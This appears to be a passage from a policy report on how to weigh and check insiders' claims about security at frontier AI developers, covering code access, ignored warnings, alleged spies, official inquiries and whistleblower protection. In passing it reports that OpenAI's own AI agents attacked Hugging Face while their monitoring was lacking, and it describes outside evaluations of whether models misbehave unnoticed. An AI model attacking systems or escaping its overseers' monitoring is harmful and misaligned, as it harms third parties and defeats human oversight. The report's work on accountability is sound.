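Research on hotlines gives another reason not to rank companies by the number of complaints. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined how actively companies used their reporting systems. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, a one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 3.8 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 9.1 per cent less paid in settlements. This is a correlation,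 and well-run companies may simply have both busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits. Still, Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, concluded that more reports don't necessarily mean more problems.

OpenAI can't take much comfort from that research, because it concerns complaints that management received and could act on. Reuters' five sources said that staff had taken their concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board. People who then talk to the press have often decided that complaining internally didn't work.

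A cluster of complaints can also reflect a real problem at the workplace they come from. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American power reactors, tracks allegations that workers are afraid to raise safety concerns. According to the NRC's *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report*, 79 per cent of these came from one region, and 30 per cent of that region's came from the Saint Lucie plant, which therefore accounted for almost a quarter of the total. The allegations about the plant's operations department proved correct. The NRC could compare plants because it takes complaints about all of them under the same rules, and no one does that for AI companies.

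Frontier developers are best compared one question at a time. For example, an ordinary engineer's account at OpenAI could access most of the company's code. It is unknown whether the same was true at Anthropic, Google or Meta, so OpenAI's weakness is the best documented but may not have been the worst.

### Rating one claim of each kind

The ratings below are likelihood ratios, so a weight of 10 would raise a reader's confidence in a claim from 50 to 91 per cent. They are rough judgments, and a careful reader could halve or double most of them without changing the order much. The third column covers the accounts alone, and the fourth adds documents, the company's concessions and later events.

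| Kind of claim | Example | Accounts alone | With other public evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed access right | Anyone with code access at OpenAI could see details of many projects | 10 | Over 100 | It had separate stores for some work |
| Documented warning | Two employees e-mailed executives about monitoring | 5 | Over 100 | It establishes the warning, and much less about the monitoring |
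| Missing practice | OpenAI did not regularly review internal tools | 4 | 10 | The three people may not have known of every review |
| Sworn account of a weak control | Hundreds of engineers could have bypassed the controls on GPT-4 | 6 | 8 | No dates, and he may not have tested it |
| Inference about attackers | Outsiders could get OpenAI's sensitive information with relative ease | 2 | 15 | The break-ins involved research material and code, not weights |
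| Motive | OpenAI's management cared more about competitors than security | 2 | 4 | An unknown number of staff held this view |
| Theft with no stated basis | State attackers regularly stole leading models' weights | 1.5 | 1.5 | No one has explained how the insiders knew |
| Personal estimate | China has spies at both OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.1 | 1.1 | Coxon described no evidence that a colleague was a spy |

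Jacob Coxon's estimate comes last although he does well on several of the criteria. He gave his name, he had worked at both companies recently, and speaking seems to have cost him money. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked towards AGI, writes in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares were due to vest. Goertzel thinks a network of activists planned the publicity around the resignation, but even he calls Coxon's fears heartfelt. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and only then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

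The dispute about Coxon's sincerity hardly matters here, because he could be sincere and still have no evidence. He rejects the label of whistleblower and says he was only repeating in public what AI researchers discuss in private. He was referring to his warnings about dangerous AI, but the description also fits the spy claim. If ten more researchers made the same claim, they would probably be reporting the same conversations.

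The claim also helps his case for slowing down. According to Infobae, he argued in the same interview that slowing the American companies would slow China as well. If China can steal whatever those companies invent, the United States loses little by pausing. That gives him a reason to overstate the chance of spies, perhaps unintentionally.

A weight of 1.1 means the claim is weak evidence, not that it is improbable. Readers should barely change their estimate of how likely it is that both companies had a Chinese recruit, whether they started at 20 or 80 per cent. Coxon's remark that the companies don't check their employees' backgrounds deserves far more weight, perhaps 5, because it is close to firsthand.

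### From loose controls to stolen weights

Many insiders have said that controls at OpenAI were loose, and the evidence supports this well for its code and documents. The same evidence is much weaker support for the claim that a state attacker could easily get the weights, and weaker still for the claim that one has.

An insider's claim that a state attacker could steal a developer's model weights adds little, because RAND's researchers doubt that even a careful developer could reliably keep out the most capable states. The insider would have to show that the theft would be easy, which takes evidence about the systems that hold the weights.

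A reader can multiply the probabilities of the steps in between, again with invented numbers. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure that too many people had access to a company's code. If they did, she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the weight servers had a comparable weakness. Given that weakness, she sees a 50 per cent chance that somebody could have copied out terabytes without setting off an alarm, and given that, a 30 per cent chance that a capable intelligence service used the opening before the company closed it. The product, 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, is about 6 per cent. Other routes, such as a bribed administrator, would raise the total chance of theft. But theft by this route is still fairly unlikely, even though she is almost certain about the code.

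The insider evidence is mostly about the early steps. Saunders's testimony and the former OpenAI researcher's account in the Harrises' follow-up could justify raising the 40 and 50 per cent figures considerably for part of 2022 to 2024, though the two accounts may not be independent of each other. Neither man is reported to have said that anyone used the flaws. The reports contain nothing comparable about Anthropic, Google or Meta.

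A reader who rejects the leap to stolen weights shouldn't conclude that the weights are safe, since a competent service would hide the theft.

The gap is much narrower for algorithmic secrets, because they were in the code, documents and chat channels that the insiders described as open. A state attacker with one recruit among OpenAI's engineers could have read the monorepo and the company-wide Slack channels without breaking into anything.

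## How an insider's security claim could be checked

Examining a few company records could change several of these ratings a lot. A general security audit might never reach those records, because auditors compare a company with a standard and have no reason to check a particular employee's claim. To check an insider's claim, an investigator has to start from the claim itself and work out which records would exist if it were true and which would exist if it were false.

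### Open code

Reuters' five sources said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. Four kinds of record would settle this for a given date:

- The permission settings on that date show which accounts could open which folders. Companies often keep a history of changes to these settings, so an administrator may be able to reconstruct them for, say, March 2023. An investigator could pick twenty engineers and three sensitive projects at random, and count how many of the sixty combinations were open.
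- The access logs show who opened the folders. If engineers from unrelated teams did, the claim is true. If none did, it may still be true, because people seldom read code they have no use for.
- The ticket or e-mail that raised the problem shows what the employee said before she had any dispute with the company, and whom she told.
- The change that closed the gap gives the date of the fix and the number of people who lost access.

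The claim would be false if the settings showed that all the sensitive projects were in separate, restricted stores at the time. The logs are the record most likely to be missing. GitHub, where OpenAI kept much of its research documentation, by default keeps most audit records for 180 days and records of who copied code for only seven days, so unless a company exported its logs, nobody can now find out who read what in 2022.

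### Ignored warnings

"We warned and were ignored" combines three claims: someone gave a warning, it reached a person who could act, and that person did not respond adequately. A dated message and its list of recipients would establish the first two. The New York Times saw such messages at OpenAI, and the company later conceded some of the points in them. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

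The third claim depends on what happened next. A ticket's history shows who took on the problem, how urgent they thought it was and when they closed it. Meeting minutes might record why an executive rejected the warning. One neglected ticket doesn't prove a pattern, as the judge's reasoning in the SolarWinds case suggests. An investigator would need to review every security concern employees raised over a year or so, count how many led to a change and measure how long each change took.

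### Spies

The claim that a spy works at a company is far harder to check, because no company record would show it. A recruited engineer opens files that his job requires, with his own password, during working hours. Evidence of spying, such as payments or instructions, is in his private accounts or with the foreign service, where his employer can't look. Even substantial evidence may not settle the question. In Abdulrahman Alfozan's case, OpenAI had a hidden recorder and camera footage, and investigators had his computer, yet prosecutors said in mid-November that they knew of no evidence of espionage.

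A search that finds nothing doesn't prove there is no spy, since a competent spy would expect to be searched. A company that singled out employees for investigation because of their nationality could break discrimination law.

An investigator would do better to check the claims made alongside the accusation. Jacob Coxon also said that AI companies don't check the backgrounds of staff doing the most dangerous work, and an investigator could quickly confirm or refute that with a sample of hiring files. Records could also show how many people can copy the model weights on their own, and whether anyone followed up on last year's alarms. An insider who suspects a particular colleague should go to the company's security staff or the FBI, because a public accusation would warn a real spy and could ruin an innocent person.

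### Who could look

| Investigator | Access | Independence | Risk to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | Can ask for any record, but relies on managers to fetch it | Directors oversee the managers but also have the company's interests to protect | High if she gives her name; Aschenbrenner says HR warned him for writing to directors |
| An investigator the company hires | Whatever the contract allows, which can be a lot | Limited, because the client sets the questions and may control the report | High if the investigator tells the company who said what |
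| A regulator or legislature | Can compel documents if it has subpoena power and uses it | Independent of the company, though officials have political aims | Low at first, but a very precise demand can give her away |
| A court | Relevant documents and sworn testimony | High, and each side attacks the other's evidence | High if she has to testify |
| A journalist | Only what sources and companies choose to show | Usually good, apart from the publisher's own interests | Depends on the reporter's care |

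A director could check the monorepo claim fastest, because she would need help from only one administrator. But the public would learn the result only if the board published it. After Sam Altman's removal and return, the law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents for OpenAI's board, but the company released only a summary in 2024. Courts are better suited to claims about ignored warnings, because lawyers can make executives explain their e-mails under oath.

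### The METR and Redwood terms

The best-documented outside investigation at a frontier developer is the one OpenAI arranged in August 2026 with METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of AI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe its terms:

- They worked at OpenAI for six days. The plan was for two, but the company invited them back twice.
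- OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July 2026. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later, the starting date that Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives for the whole inquiry.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions about the models and their behaviour. They excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.
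- The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They requested data, and OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, among other things. They also spoke to nine researchers in some depth.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators added a statement that, apart from the places they had marked, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.
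- They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of one of its models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate.

Readers can learn from the redaction statement that OpenAI didn't quietly cut anything the investigators thought mattered. They can also see where it cut a passage on how it trained and used the main model. The investigators also tested whether OpenAI had given them enough data. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random, looked for the transcript behind each one, and concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant message board activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that the transcripts themselves held a bit over 90 per cent of it. Somebody checking the monorepo claim could run a similar test by choosing twenty staff accounts herself and seeing whether they could open what the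 company's permission list implied.

But the statement covers only information that bore on the investigators' conclusions, which were about what the agents did. An outsider therefore can't tell from the report whether OpenAI's security was good or whether its staff had warned anyone. When Representative Greg Casar asked about the incident, OpenAI nevertheless cited the report, along with a conference talk, a blog post and technical reports, according to a later letter from his office.

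To check an insider's claim, investigators would have to choose the period under review, which might run back to 2022, and extract the permission history themselves or watch an administrator do it. They would also need to interview staff without telling the company who said what.

### Official demands in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face led to several official inquiries, and at least one explicitly included a request for records of employees' concerns. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They told the company to preserve its records and asked for those on its testing, its monitoring and "employee concerns", according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. That phrase is broad enough to include the two employees' e-mails. A preservation demand mainly stops a company from deleting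 records, and no state seems to have published anything it received in reply.

The Alabama Attorney General (2026) used a stronger tool that month, a subpoena ordering OpenAI to appear and produce documents. The subpoena defines OpenAI to include its employees and board members, so it could cover internal e-mails. It is not publicly known what, if anything, the company handed over.

Members of Congress have had less success. The Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing on the incident, including why the company hadn't noticed it sooner, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). In a briefing, a company can choose what to say and doesn't have to produce documents. Casar and his co-signatories received the list of public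 reports described above. In September they told OpenAI and Anthropic that the companies' unwillingness to provide the information was "deeply concerning".

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, including Casar, sent OpenAI eleven more sets of questions, due by 13 November. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, they complained that the company's August reply had not mentioned the two employees' warnings. The omission is weak evidence of concealment, because a company answering a general letter about an incident has no obligation to volunteer its most damaging e-mails. But it shows how little such letters can achieve. The signatories belong to the minority party and can't issue subpoenas, and no reply to the October questions seems to have become public.

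Senators had asked a better question in a July 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz: "Have OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's cybersecurity practices?" An honest company can hardly answer that by describing its policies. But a plain "yes" would reveal little unless the senators also asked what the concerns were, when they were raised and what the company did about each.

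California has gone furthest. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served an investigative subpoena around the start of October. He sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". If that is right, the state had received no internal warnings by the time it sued.

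OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Both accounts could be true, since a company can give many briefings and still hand over few documents.

The warnings are now most likely to become public through the lawsuit. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it tested its models, and that its culture put rapid development ahead of safety. The e-mails about monitoring are directly relevant to both allegations, so the state's lawyers will presumably request them during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. The monorepo is less relevant to an attack by OpenAI's own agents, and the company could reasonably resist producing its permission records. Judges also often let companies keep discovery material confidential until someone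 uses it in court, and the case could be settled before then.

The Federal Trade Commission is conducting an industry-wide inquiry as well, but Myrow notes that these can take years.

### Protecting the person who spoke

Details that make a claim checkable can also identify its source. Suppose 3,000 people could open OpenAI's monorepo, 40 of them worked on one sensitive project, and six received an e-mail about its open folder. A source who says that staff could read one another's projects is one of 3,000. If she names the project, she may be one of 40, and if she quotes the e-mail, she is one of six. The executives who received the warnings about monitoring knew who had sent them, so they would have suspected the two senders first, whether or not either ever spoke to a reporter. Claims about the monorepo are safer to make and easier to corroborate, because so many people could have made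 them.

A leak investigation can extend to employees' personal phones. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after an investigation that followed a September news story about the design of its Astra model and was unrelated to complaints about theft. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff asked Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three METR and Redwood investigators, but this couldn't hide that they had been talking to him.

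OpenAI says it fired the three for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns, and that using Signal wasn't the only reason. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. Korbak was on the team OpenAI had assigned to work with the investigators. Whoever is right, other employees could easily conclude that talking to an outside investigator is risky, and Korbak says colleagues have told him they are afraid to do so.

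An investigator can reduce the danger of exposing a source by making her request much broader than the tip. If a source tells her about one folder in March 2023, she can ask for the permission history of the whole monorepo from 2022 to 2024. That history will include the folder, and the company can't tell which one interested her. The company may object that the request is excessive, but a regulator can insist. A journalist can't, but can find a second person who knows the same fact for a different reason, or paraphrase a message whose exact wording only six people saw.

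The source can also protect herself, mostly by not gathering new evidence. An engineer who opens ten restricted folders to prove that she can will appear in the same access logs as anyone stealing files, and may have broken her contract. Wang says OpenAI told her that she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's e-mail. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier and opened a sensitive message by mistake, while OpenAI says the access itself wasn't the problem. Sending a lawyer a dated note of where the records are would be safer than copying them.

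### Outside channels and their limits

An employee who doesn't trust her managers can take a concern to a regulator, as anonymous OpenAI staff did with the SEC in 2024, or to a lawyer. She can also use Third Opinion, a service run by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative, to ask outside experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. These experts can tell her whether a weakness sounds serious, but they can't check the company's records to see whether it exists.

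Outside researchers working inside a company can look at its records. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" and told its employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures, the Journal reports. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, it is giving them access to things such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their first assessments are about whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice, and none of the four has the job of finding out whether a spy could copy the company's research.

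OpenAI's rules also make it hard for an employee to approach the assessors privately. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, HeadTopics' repost of an NPR report. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem free to talk to employees at all. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

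Under publication terms that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish something it learned from OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is better than silence, but asking for the attestation reveals to OpenAI what Apollo has heard, and a short list of approved employees makes the source easier to identify.
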